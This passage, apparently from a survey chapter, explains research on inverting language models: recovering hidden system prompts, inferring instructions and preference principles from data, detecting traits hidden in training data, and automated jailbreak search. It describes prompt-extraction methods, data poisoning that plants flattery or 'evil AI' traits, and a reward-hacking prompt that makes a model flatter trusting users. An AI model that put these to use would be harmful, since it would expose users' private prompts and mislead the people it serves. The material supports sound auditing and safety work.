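Many prompts produce similar replies, so Zhang and colleagues put more weight on meaning than on exact wording. They use cosine similarity, which compares lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the original and recovered prompts. Poor guesses can still score high on this measure. When Morris and colleagues had GPT-3.5 guess prompts from lists of probable tokens, the guesses scored 78 out of 100 on cosine similarity, but had a BLEU score of 4 and no exact matches. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting cosine similarity because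 scores tend to be very high whatever the method.

Another option is to ask a language model whether the recovered prompt and the original would probably produce similar outputs. On 500 system prompts, the invariant latent space method recovered only two exactly (0.4%), but GPT-4o answered yes for 94% of the 500. GPT-4o saw only the prompts, so it was predicting whether the outputs would be similar without comparing any.

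An example from Ye and colleagues shows what such a judgement can overlook. A system prompt told a chatbot for older people to offer companionship, avoid complex language and give reminders about appointments and medications. The recovered version kept the companionship and simple language, but left out the reminders and added a "vast knowledge base" that the original didn't mention. The two chatbots might seem alike in many conversations, but someone using the recovered prompt to investigate a missed dose of medicine would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had not been told to give reminders.

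### What makes recovery harder

One difficulty is recovering long prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of output2prompt on system prompts of about 200 tokens, then tested it on longer ones. When the original prompts averaged 433 tokens, the recovered versions averaged 204, so more than half of the text was missing. BLEU fell from 37 to 14, while cosine similarity stayed above 97.

Unfamiliar prompts reduce accuracy more. After training on general instructions, output2prompt had a token F1 of 80 on similar prompts but only 30 on ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, where exact recovery was close to zero. For system prompts, F1 was 74 on a synthetic collection but 38 on real ones from OpenAI's store. GPT-3.5 had written all the synthetic prompts from the names and descriptions of real apps, so an inverse model could learn its phrasing. The real prompts are closer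 to what an auditor would face.

Sampling settings affect methods differently. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, and a setting of 1 leaves its probabilities unchanged. Recovery from one distribution works best at 1 and gets worse at higher or lower temperatures, or when the provider removes improbable tokens. output2prompt benefits from varied replies, and its BLEU score rose from 45 at a temperature of 1 to 57 at 1.5. The invariant latent space method, given a single reply, had a BLEU score of 35 at 0.5 and 30 at 2.

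Inverse models also lose accuracy when the target changes. The inverse model that Morris and colleagues trained on Llama 2 7B Chat had a token F1 of 76 on that model, but 44 on the 13-billion-parameter version. PILS fell from 84 to 38 when Nazir and colleagues moved it from Llama 2 Chat to Mistral 7B Instruct, whereas output2prompt fell from 80 to 61. They suggest that probabilities contain quirks of a particular model, which help as long as the target stays the same, while an inverse model trained on text has to learn more general patterns. Even though output2prompt uses text, its exact recovery rate fell from 21% to between 6% and 9% on three other models.

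Most of the target models in these experiments are small, and many are several years old. Newer models may be harder to invert. With the same number of steps, PILS recovered 45% of general instructions from Llama 2 Chat and 33% from Llama 3 Instruct. Nazir and colleagues suspect that more thorough safety and instruction training explains the difference, but they did not test this directly.

### Accountability and privacy

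A hidden system prompt may tell an assistant to favour certain products, avoid certain subjects or withhold information from customers. Morris and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot properly scrutinise or regulate language models without access to such prompts. They also recognise the risk to privacy. A method that recovers instructions the public ought to know about can also recover a medical question that a user typed in confidence.

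How accurately a prompt must be recovered depends on the purpose. Someone copying an app needs only a prompt that works about as well as the original. Someone looking for private information may need only one name or diagnosis. An auditor who accuses a bank of telling its assistant to conceal fees has to show that the prompt contains that instruction, and inverse models both omit and invent clauses. Current methods therefore give auditors leads that they still have to confirm, while an imperfect recovery may already be enough to harm a user or developer.

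Conditional instructions are a particular problem for audits. Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that makes a model act as a historian until the user enters a keyword, and as a futuristic technologist after that. Without the keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historian's instructions, because the replies contain no sign of the rest. An audit could likewise miss an instruction that applied only to complaints, or only to questions about a competitor. Even if a recovered prompt looks harmless, auditors should still question the model about the subjects that concern them.

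Providers can make recovery harder by withholding token probabilities. Many services report only a few of them, but outsiders can sometimes work out the rest through a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. Nazir and colleagues note that removing this setting would block their attack, but it would also remove a feature that some customers use. Morris and colleagues thought the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and always choose the most probable token. Text alone still carries information about the prompt, however. Ye and colleagues recovered 7% of prompts exactly, with a token F1 of 60, from one reply per prompt at a temperature of 0.5. They also tried adding noise inside the target model, which reduced recovery but made the model's normal output worse.

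Results for Llama 2 7B Chat suggest that withholding probabilities protects a prompt's exact wording considerably, but its general content much less. On general instructions, going from 64 steps of probabilities to 64 text replies cuts exact recovery from 51% to 21%, but token F1 only from 89 to 80. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on keeping prompts secret, and users not to put confidential information in prompts whose outputs will be public.

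Without output probabilities, auditors lose the precision they need most. They also can't calculate how likely a service's known replies are with and without a suspected clause, so they have to compare many sampled replies instead. A provider could avoid some of this conflict between protecting its prompt and allowing audits by giving vetted auditors both the system prompt and the probabilities, and keeping both from the public. The auditors could then check whether the disclosed prompt accounts for the replies customers receive.

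## Can one instruction explain a whole set of outputs?

One instruction can often account for a whole set of outputs. Language models can usually guess the instruction if its effects are visible in the text. If the effects are fainter, finding it requires a search that uses the model's probabilities. Either approach can return an instruction that fits the outputs but did not cause them.

Inverse models reconstruct the prompt behind one reply or a small group of replies. Other methods look for what many examples share, such as a task, a set of standards or a hidden preference. An auditor might use these other methods to examine a training dataset from an outside supplier.

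### Guessing the instruction from examples

In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) gave a language model five pairs of inputs and outputs and asked for the one instruction that connects them. Their prompt began with "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs" and a statement that the friend had written an output for each input. It then listed the pairs and ended with the unfinished sentence "The instruction was". For pairs of casual and formal sentences, the model completed it with "translate the inputs into more formal language".

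More than one instruction can fit the same input-output pairs. If the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot", the instruction might be to list the three-letter words or to list the words that contain a T. Honovich and colleagues showed people five pairs for each of 24 tasks, and in all but one task, at least four out of five people described the task correctly.

The researchers scored the model's instructions in two ways. BERTScore measures how closely an instruction resembles one that a person wrote. It compares a language model's representations of the words, so paraphrases can score well. Execution accuracy measures how often a model produces the correct output when it applies the instruction to 100 new inputs without seeing any examples.

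| Who wrote the instructions | BERTScore | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.0 | 66.4 |
| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | 44.4 | 43.6 |
| GPT-3, the same size without that training | 14.6 | 6.5 |

Scoring instructions by their resemblance to real ones rewards empty instructions in the right format. GPT-3 often wrote "Write an output for every input", which shares enough words with real instructions to raise its BERTScore. Execution accuracy gives low scores to these, but it depends on how one particular model responds to the instruction. For plurals, InstructGPT often suggested adding an "s" to each word. This is wrong for "life", but the model that carried out the instruction wrote "lives" anyway. For antonyms, the most common suggestion was "Reverse the input". A person might take that to mean reversing the meaning, but the model reversed the letters.

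The oddest case was the task of putting sentences into the passive voice. About a quarter of GPT-3's instructions read "The friend wrote the following output:", which doesn't describe a task. These words often led the other model to rephrase the input in the passive, and GPT-3 had higher execution accuracy here than InstructGPT. An instruction can therefore produce the right outputs without describing what they have in common.

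### Searching for a better instruction

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, replaced the single guess with a search called Automatic Prompt Engineer. A language model proposes about 50 instructions from a few example pairs. The method tests each instruction on some of the training examples, discards the low-scoring instructions, tests the rest on more examples, and returns the best one. The model can also write variations on the leading candidates, though this helped only slightly.

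The search did at least as well as human-written instructions on each of the same 24 tasks. Its accuracy averaged 81% over the middle half of the results, compared with 75% for the human-written instructions. It also beat the single-guess method on every task, so some of InstructGPT's earlier failures came from using only its first answer.

A wider search is more likely to find instructions that exploit a flaw in the score. One task was to write a word that rhymes with the input, and four of the five leading instructions told the model to repeat the input. Every word rhymes with itself, so these instructions scored almost perfectly. They did much worse when Zhou and colleagues added ordinary examples of rhymes to the prompt, because the examples conflicted with the instruction. In another experiment, which rewarded truthful answers, some instructions led the model to reply "No comment".

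In one experiment, they had InstructGPT solve problems after the known prompt "Let's think step by step", kept only the solutions that reached the right answer, and searched for the phrase that made those solutions most probable. The search returned a longer phrase about working step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". On one set of arithmetic problems, the new phrase raised accuracy from 78.7% to 82.0%.

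The result is an improvement if the goal is a better prompt, but it misidentifies the prompt that produced the solutions. The extra words may reflect the filtering, because removing the wrong answers left solutions that looked like the work of a model told to be careful. An auditor who receives only a filtered dataset faces the same problem, since the best-fitting instruction may describe the filtering as well as the source.

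### Written principles behind preferences

Sometimes the evidence is a set of choices. The annotators who compare pairs of responses for training seldom record their reasons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, infer reasons from the choices. The name refers to constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges responses according to a written list of principles, or constitution. The inverse problem is to find the constitution c that gives

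maximum agreement(original choices, choices made using c), with at most n principles in c

Agreement is the percentage of pairs in which a model that follows c picks the same response as the annotator.

The method has five steps. First, a language model looks at each pair of responses and proposes principles that would explain the choice between them, such as "select the more polite output". The method then groups similar principles, keeps one at random from each group, and has a model test each remaining principle on the whole dataset. For each pair, the model decides whether the principle favours one response or does not apply. Finally, the method discards principles that rarely apply or are wrong more often than right, and ranks the rest by correct choices minus incorrect ones. Skipping the testing and filtering hurt the results more than any other change.

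Findeis and colleagues first checked the method on 30 pairs that followed three invented rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles often matched the rules closely. Real preferences are harder to check, because a model may match annotators' choices without relying on the constitution. The researchers therefore reversed every choice in a set of human preferences. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution inferred from 65 reversed pairs, it matched 66% of the reversed choices in 65 new pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so low agreement may mean that the model could not follow the principles, not that the principles are wrong.

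The method can also reveal biases in training data. In PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, annotators chose an overly long response in 57.7% of the pairs where that principle applied. They chose a response that put neutrality above information in 58.0% of relevant pairs, compared with 40.8% in Chatbot Arena, a more general collection.

These figures do not show why annotators made their choices. An annotator may have preferred a long response because it contained a useful fact, and a principle of choosing the longer response would still fit. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and warn that people could select whichever one suits their prejudices about a demographic group. A principle that fits can still be worth acting on, because a model trained on the data may learn to write long responses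 whatever the annotators' reasons were. Methods that recover a numerical reward function may predict choices more accurately, but a developer can read and edit a list of principles.

### Traits that nobody can see in the data

Proposing an instruction from examples works only if a person or model can see the pattern. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025, readers can't see it. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of owls, responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. Developers then train a "student" model on the responses, and the student becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The same process can pass on misaligned behaviour, so a dataset may be unsafe even if readers find nothing wrong with it.

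Hu and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 OpenAI model, could infer the teacher's instruction from such numbers. They used OPRO, a method in which a model proposes prompts, receives a score for how well each one predicts the data, and then proposes more. GPT-5.4-mini proposed 400 prompts per run over 50 rounds. None of its 20 final prompts named the animal, and one described a "strict numeric puzzle solver".

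The same model, GPT-5.4-mini, did well when the instruction had a visible effect. When Hu and colleagues told a teacher to write only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7, the model recovered that rule in all five runs. Its failure on the animal data therefore came more from the evidence than from an inability to describe patterns. The trait slightly shifts which numbers the teacher tends to choose, and detecting those shifts requires the teacher's probabilities.

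### Why the real prompt should fit best

Hu and colleagues search for a system prompt s that makes the teacher's responses as probable as possible. They measure the fit by a loss:

L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s)

Here x is a request, such as a list of numbers to continue, and y is the teacher's response. A lower loss means that the prompt predicts the responses better. If the real prompt is s*, the loss splits into two parts:

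L(s) = L(s*) + average KL divergence between the responses under s* and under s

The first part is the randomness that remains when one knows the real prompt, and it is the same for every candidate. The second part is never negative and, by the injectivity theorem, is zero only for the real prompt, so every other prompt has a higher expected loss.

For example, suppose that under the real prompt the next number is 7 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. The real prompt has an expected loss of 0.673, and a prompt that makes the two numbers equally likely has an expected loss of 0.693. A prompt that gives 7 a probability of 0.8 correctly makes 7 more likely, but its expected loss is 0.778 because its loss is high whenever the number is 3. The prompt with the correct probabilities has the lowest expected loss. Many small differences like these can point to a preference that no single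 response reveals.

The argument assumes unlimited data drawn directly from the teacher's full distribution, but the actual datasets contain 10,000 responses. The software that generated them excluded unlikely tokens and discouraged repetition, and Hu and colleagues removed badly formatted responses. The real prompt might therefore not have the lowest loss on an auditor's data. A more serious obstacle is that nobody can test every possible prompt.

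### From a learned prompt to words

Hu and colleagues call their search method SALVE, for Search-Aided Latent Verbalization. It works in three steps.

1. It learns a soft prompt, which is a sequence of vectors that takes the place of prompt text and need not match any words. SALVE uses 128 vectors in the position of the system prompt and adjusts them by gradient descent to lower the loss, leaving the model's weights alone.
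2. It asks the model, with the soft prompt in place, to repeat its system prompt. The model often responds with readable text about whatever the vectors represent. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token, as earlier researchers did, mostly produces nonsense.
3. It builds the final text one sentence at a time with a beam search, which keeps several candidates and extends the best. In each round, the model writes 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts. SALVE measures the loss of all 64 on a fixed set of 256 training examples and keeps the best four. After 12 rounds, it returns the partial or complete prompt with the lowest loss.

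The last step is needed because the model doesn't reliably describe the soft prompt. It sometimes gives a stock answer such as "You are a helpful assistant", or repeats the request. The search can abandon these answers early because the loss on a prompt's opening sentence predicts the loss on the whole prompt fairly well.

The method requires the dataset, and it needs the model's weights to calculate gradients. One run took about an hour and a half on a data-centre GPU.

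### Low loss and readable text can both mislead

Hu and colleagues compared SALVE with other methods by running each one five times on each of four datasets, whose teachers loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The table includes LARGO, an earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words, and GBDA, which uses gradients to learn a probability distribution over tokens. The third column shows how much of the gap in loss between no prompt and the real prompt each method closed. For SALVE, this is (0.523 − 0.437) / (0.523 − 0.410), or 76%.

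| Prompt | Loss | Gap closed | Runs that named the animal | Answers that chose the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompt | 0.410 | 100% | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 76% | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 65% | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 63% | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| No prompt | 0.523 | 0% | – | 4% |
| OPRO with GPT-5.4-mini | 0.551 | Below zero | 0 of 20 | 9% |

Five further methods also failed to name the animal in any run.

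LARGO and GBDA have almost the same loss, but LARGO named the animal in about a third of its runs, while GBDA returned only gibberish. An auditor could not tell the two methods apart from the loss alone.

A readable prompt can also be the wrong explanation. On the owl data, LARGO closed about two-thirds of the gap on average but never named the owl. Its best prompt described an enthusiast for "Bumblebee like birds". Someone who didn't know the answer might have found this odd but specific description convincing. A model given LARGO's prompts for this dataset chose the owl in only 2% of answers.

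The last column of the table reports tests of the prompts outside the original task. An auditor must guess which questions to ask before running such a test, and a readable prompt helps with the guess. If the search returns a prompt about owls, the obvious next step is to ask the trained student about owls.

Beam search made little difference in this comparison. A simpler version of SALVE, which samples a similar number of complete prompts and keeps the best, also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. LARGO takes only one description from each soft prompt, which suggests that much of SALVE's advantage over it comes from trying and scoring many descriptions.

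Hu and colleagues also found that training a student is an unreliable way to check a dataset. Students based on two Llama 3 models hardly changed their favourite animal after the standard training, but SALVE still recovered the trait from their data. When the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt during both training and testing, the preference appeared. Training only the vectors that represent the model's input tokens had a similar effect. A dataset that looks harmless under one training method may therefore pass on its trait under another.

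### Mixed, steered and selected data

Real training data usually come from several sources. Hu and colleagues replaced part of each animal dataset with numbers that carried no preference, then trained students and ran SALVE on the mixtures. SALVE began to name the animal at about the same dilution at which students began to prefer it. This is useful to auditors, who mainly need warning of data that would change a model.

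SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from activation steering instead of a prompt. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it writes. SALVE's final prompt named the animal in 22 of 108 runs, compared with 9 for the version without beam search. In another 36 runs, the search tried a prompt that named the animal but selected a different prompt with a lower loss. Hu and colleagues suggest that a prompt cannot express everything that a change inside the model can, so a more general description may fit the numbers better.

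Even the 22 successes vary in quality, because any mention of the animal counted. One prompt from the dog data asked whether owners should have their dogs neutered, and one from the eagle data repeatedly listed eagles, falcons, hawks and owls. Neither expresses a preference for the animal, though an auditor might still guess the preference from them.

The most realistic test used existing preference data. A technique called Logit-Linear Selection can hide a trait in such data without changing a word. Somebody chooses a system prompt s* and gives each pair of responses a weight:

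w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s*) − log p(y⁻ | x, s*)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

Here y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The weight is high if the system prompt makes a model favour the preferred response more strongly than it would otherwise. Keeping only the pairs with high weights, after adjusting for length, produces a dataset that looks ordinary but trains models to behave as the system prompt describes.

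Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 pairs out of 740,000 in this way, using one prompt that called for extreme flattery and another that described an evil AI. They ran SALVE on five models, four of which they had not used to select the pairs. To score a recovered prompt, they adapted a procedure from AuditBench, a benchmark for alignment audits. Claude Sonnet 5 read the prompt and made five predictions about how training on the data would change a model, and a second copy judged whether any of them matched the hidden trait. On average, the predictions included the trait 65% of the time for flattery and 75% for the evil AI. The version without beam search scored 46% and 44%.

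Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost always scored zero, which suggests that the traits were not artifacts of SALVE. The exception was an empty prompt returned by one run, which scored 40% for flattery. Claude Sonnet 5 often included flattery in its five guesses even when the prompt was empty, presumably because flattery is a common fault in language models. A moderate score is therefore weak evidence for a trait that an auditor would suspect anyway.

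The recovered prompts also contain invented details. One prompt from the flattery data included a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". Another specified what percentage of responses should include pictures of cats. A prompt recovered with a Qwen model switched between English and Chinese and gave the evil AI a name that combined stray characters with the Chinese for "Lich King". An auditor can look for themes that recur across several runs and models, but shouldn't assume that a person wrote any particular sentence.

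Hu and colleagues have early evidence that SALVE can help against a different kind of attack, in which an attacker trains a model on harmful examples written in a cipher, so that each example looks innocuous to a reader who doesn't know the cipher. SALVE recovered prompts that described the harmful instructions in plain language and often stated them outright.

### Putting a reward into words

A similar search can show what a reward function encourages. Reinforcement learning sometimes leads a model to reward hack, or get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the designer wanted. The strategy is stored in the model's weights, where nobody can read it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) leave the weights unchanged and optimize the system prompt instead, so any strategy the search finds has to appear in the prompt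 in some form.

The method uses a prompt optimiser called GEPA. One language model attempts a set of tasks under a starting prompt, and the reward function scores its responses. A second model reads the tasks, responses and scores, and writes a better system prompt. GEPA repeats the cycle and keeps the prompts whose responses score highest.

Biddulph and Carroll built three training environments with deliberate flaws.

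| Environment | Task | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Half the questions include a hint towards a wrong answer, and following it earns reward |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Respond to users with false or speculative beliefs | Agreement earns reward if the user has a record of trusting AI uncritically |
| Word Chain | Link words through familiar phrases, then criticise the result | A model that admits to weak links risks a lower grade |

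In the sycophancy environment, one optimised prompt set out the whole strategy. It instructed the model to look through its record of the user's past behaviour. If the user consulted professionals or checked facts, the model was to explain that there was no evidence for the belief. If the user followed advice without question, the model was to confirm the belief and support it with technical jargon. The optimised prompts also often recommended sending sceptical users to mental health professionals, and the reward function did give credit for suggesting that these users talk to a human.

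The researchers compared the optimised prompts with chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack. In all three environments, models that had learned through reinforcement learning to hack at similar rates mentioned the hack less consistently in their reasoning. In the sycophancy environment, the models very rarely mentioned that they were treating trusting users differently from less trusting ones.

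Biddulph and Carroll chose environments in which a model can hack without reasoning about it first, so the comparison favours prompts. They expect chain of thought to be more revealing in programming tasks, where cheating usually takes some planning. In any environment, though, prompts have the advantage that a person can read a single prompt before anyone uses the model, whereas reasoning about a rare input appears only when that input arrives.

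A written strategy is also easy to edit. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the parts of each prompt that described hacking. In general, hacking became less common, the flawed reward fell, and performance on what the designers wanted improved. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because it shows that the deleted text contributed to the behaviour. Developers could also use the prompt to fix the environment. In Word Chain, for instance, they could remove the model's comments on its own work before the answer reaches the grader.

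### What an optimised prompt can miss

An optimised prompt describes one way to earn reward. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward may have found another, and in two of the three environments no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Some strategies may be hard to put into words. Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap in reward by giving the prompt optimiser, GEPA, responses from a model already trained by reinforcement learning, which helped even when they withheld the model's reasoning. The resulting prompt comes closer to explaining what that model learned, though it can still leave out whatever GEPA failed to imitate.

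An optimised prompt may also leave out a hack that the model already uses, because the model doesn't need to be told to use it. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation. The researchers had to strengthen the original request for criticism before the hack showed up in the optimised prompts. Developers who find no hack in a prompt should therefore check how the model behaved before optimisation.

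The starting prompt can cause problems too. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues report that GEPA reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 23.81% to 13.50% when it started with a defective prompt. They also argue that the sequence of revisions is hard to interpret. Even if the final prompt is in plain English, it may not show why the optimiser selected it or whether a better strategy exists.

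Optimisers can also exploit a score through wording that looks harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares reward hacking that comes from changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and editing its prompt. The paper uses mathematical results about selecting the best of several outputs, but does not assume that their guarantees also hold for prompt editing.

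In some of Biddulph and Carroll's cases, the editing model removed the main description of a hack but left phrases that still encouraged it. One prompt described the model as a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it more likely to copy a wrong answer from a hint disguised as a grading program. In the sycophancy environment, an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model endorse users' delusions. The edits made hacking less common but did not stop it. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could probably spot such phrases, and they developed a way to shorten prompts by removing instructions that do not help to earn reward. Even after a careful edit, developers would need to measure the model's behaviour again, because they cannot tell from the text alone which phrases still have an effect.

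## How are prompts found that produce a given behaviour?

Researchers search for prompts that make the behaviour likely, and many now train a language model to write them. Red teams use this form of backward inference, in which any plausible prompt that leads to the target behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice, is a correct answer.

Early methods searched over the tokens of the prompt directly. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Erik Jones and colleagues, 2023) as an example. A gradient-guided search uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the target output more probable, tests the most promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. As in the earlier examples, the search tends to return unreadable strings, which vastly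 outnumber readable ones and which its score does not penalise. Li and colleagues add that developers can easily detect and block such strings.

### Training an investigator

Li and colleagues instead trained an investigator agent in three stages. The agent, based on Llama-3.1 8B, reads a target response and writes a prompt to elicit it. This is a form of amortised inference. The computationally intensive search happens once, during training, and the agent can then propose prompts for new targets without starting again.

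1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The investigator learns to predict prompts from responses, using the swapped pairs described earlier. For ordinary web text, the researchers used a million pairs. At this point the investigator writes prompts on the right subject, but they often fail to produce the response.
2. **Preference optimisation.** The investigator writes several prompts for each target response, and the researchers calculate how probable the response is under each one. They then train the investigator to favour the better prompt in each pair. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), often relies on human judgements, but here the target model's probabilities decide which prompt wins.
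3. **Frank-Wolfe iterations.** DPO tends to settle on one trick, usually telling the model to repeat the target text. The researchers therefore train further investigators, with a reward that favours strategies the earlier ones did not use.

The reward in the last stage is

reward = log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the target model gives response y to prompt x, and q(x | y) is the probability that the earlier investigators, taken together, would write that prompt. The parameter λ sets the size of the novelty bonus. Suppose λ is 0.5. A familiar prompt that produces the response 90% of the time, and that earlier investigators write 1% of the time, scores about 2.2. A new prompt that produces it only 30% of the time, but that earlier investigators write 0.01% of the time, scores about 3.4. The final system is an average of all the investigators, so it keeps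 the familiar strategies as well as the new ones.

For a target passage about red pandas, the DPO investigator wrote a prompt that nearly copied the passage. A later investigator wrote a fact sheet giving the animal's common names, size and weight, which led into the passage more naturally. Across 4,096 target passages, DPO reduced a measure of prompt variety from 0.90 to 0.40, and the combined system raised it to 1.43.

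Testers often want to describe a behaviour in words instead of supplying an exact response. To allow this, Li and colleagues used two investigators. One writes a response that fits the description, and the other writes a prompt meant to produce that response. A single investigator trained directly on a judge's score did no better than supervised fine-tuning alone.

### How often the investigators succeeded

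Li and colleagues tested four kinds of target on versions of Llama-3.1 8B. The investigator had 25 attempts per target, and a target counts as a success in the table if any attempt worked.

| Target | Test of success | After supervised fine-tuning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 574 harmful sentences | The model writes the exact sentence | 3% | 98% |
| 50 harmful requests | A GPT-4 grader judges that the model complied | 42% | 98% |
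| 3,600 common misconceptions | A model judges that the response supports the false belief | 82% | 85% |
| 3,804 unusual personas, taken from a manual of mental disorders | A model judges that the response fits the description | 76% | 81% |

These figures do not show how often a single prompt works. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a 7.4% chance would be enough to succeed on 85% of targets within 25 attempts. The extra training raised success rates substantially for harmful requests, which the model had learned to refuse, but by only a few points for misconceptions and personas.

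The judges also count some doubtful cases as successes. One target was the belief that red capes anger bulls. The investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use, and the model answered that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to chase. Another target was the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten, and the model added an explanation of the enzymes in vampire saliva. The matador answer could mislead a user, but the vampire answer only continues a fictional story. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their investigators sometimes exploited the judges, and that the grader for harmful requests produces some false positives.

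### Models that can fill in a prompt

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so Li and colleagues needed a separate model to work backward from a response to a prompt. A masked diffusion language model fills gaps in a text over several passes, using the words on both sides of each gap. In principle, a researcher can give it a response, leave the prompt blank and sample one.

*Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (Fujinuma and Sakaguchi, 2026) found that two public models, LLaDA and Dream, are bad at filling in missing parts of a prompt. During instruction training, their developers had hidden parts of the responses but never parts of the prompts. In one example, LLaDA filled the blank part of a prompt with only end-of-text markers.

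Fujinuma and Sakaguchi trained the models further with gaps in both the prompts and the responses. They then gave a model a few worked examples with parts of the instructions missing, sampled several ways of filling them in, and kept whichever worked best on the examples. The task was to grade writing, and they measured how well the model's grades correlated with people's. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.08 for the public version of LLaDA using instructions it had filled in. Further training with gaps only in the responses raised this to 0.41, and with gaps in both to 0.55.

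The completed instructions did not always keep the original meaning. On one grading scale, the model replaced descriptions such as "poor" and "good" with bare numbers such as 1.2 and 4.8. The numbers encouraged decimal grades, which agreed better with human grades. This functional recovery improved the prompt but would not help an auditor who wanted to know what the original scale said.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) applies Fujinuma and Sakaguchi's idea to red-teaming, although they did not look for harmful behaviour themselves. It uses a diffusion model to sample prompts that suit a target response, then tries them against a different model. The samples reflect what the diffusion model has learned about prompts and responses, so testers still have to try each one on the model they are auditing.

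### When the behaviour is rare

If a model almost never shows a behaviour, nearly every prompt scores zero, which gives an investigator little to learn from. In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab that includes several of Li's co-authors, proposed a substitute reward called the propensity bound, or PRBO. The lab's profile in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes PRBO as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet a written description.

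The method samples responses from a proposal model, which shows the behaviour more readily than the target does. It then corrects for how likely the target is to write the same responses. For a fixed prompt, let S(y) be a positive score for response y, p(y) its probability under the target model and q(y) its probability under the proposal model. A bound of this kind follows from the fact that the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms:

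log(average score under p) ≥ average over q of [log S(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)]

Suppose that only two responses show the behaviour, and both score 1. The target produces one of them 0.08% of the time and the other 0.02%, so its true rate is 0.1%. If the proposal model produces each response half the time, the bound is 0.08%. If it produces only the less common one, the bound is 0.02%. When calculated exactly, the bound never exceeds the true rate, but a poor proposal model can make it far too low, so a low bound is not evidence of safety. The bound helps with training because it can distinguish a prompt that makes the behaviour slightly more likely from one that has no effect, even if the target has not yet shown the behaviour in any sample.

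Transluce used the bound to train investigators against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

Burzyński and colleagues later tested PRBO on prohibited requests, using their own choice of proposal model. They trained investigators on eight requests and tested them on 39 others. Against Google's Gemma 4 31B, 60% of the prompts from PRBO-trained investigators succeeded, compared with 7% from investigators trained directly against the target. But when they trained a separate investigator for each of several difficult requests, PRBO almost never succeeded in 11 of 12 settings. The investigator often still refused to help with red-teaming at the end of training. They also tried a curriculum, which starts with a version of the target that rarely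 refuses and gradually restores its refusals. It did better than PRBO in all 12 settings but worse on the 39 new requests.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 such behaviour patterns in six open models, each appearing in response to a single user message. Some are harmless, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering an English question about ethics in Russian. Others are dangerous, such as encouraging a seriously ill user to die in order to save the family money.

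The searches exploited gaps in the judge's instructions. An early judge for self-harm, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as an instance of the behaviour. People therefore labelled the transcripts the searches had found, and a language model revised the instructions until the judge consistently agreed with the labels.

### Finding a prompt and estimating a rate

Finding a prompt shows that the behaviour is possible. How often it occurs in use also depends on how often people send such prompts:

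frequency = sum over all prompts x of p(x) × p(behaviour | x)

Here p(x) is the share of conversations that contain prompt x. Suppose one type of prompt produces the behaviour 30% of the time but appears in one conversation in 10 million, while another produces it 0.1% of the time but appears in 1% of conversations. The second type causes over 300 times as many incidents, but a search for the most effective prompt would return the first.

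Chowdhury and colleagues resampled responses to each prompt in their catalogue and found that the behaviours occurred at rates from 1% to nearly 100%. These rates estimate p(behaviour | x), the probability of the behaviour given a particular prompt, so they don't show how often users encounter it. Schwettmann acknowledges this limit in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, and suggests measuring behaviours on real user data or with realistic simulated users.

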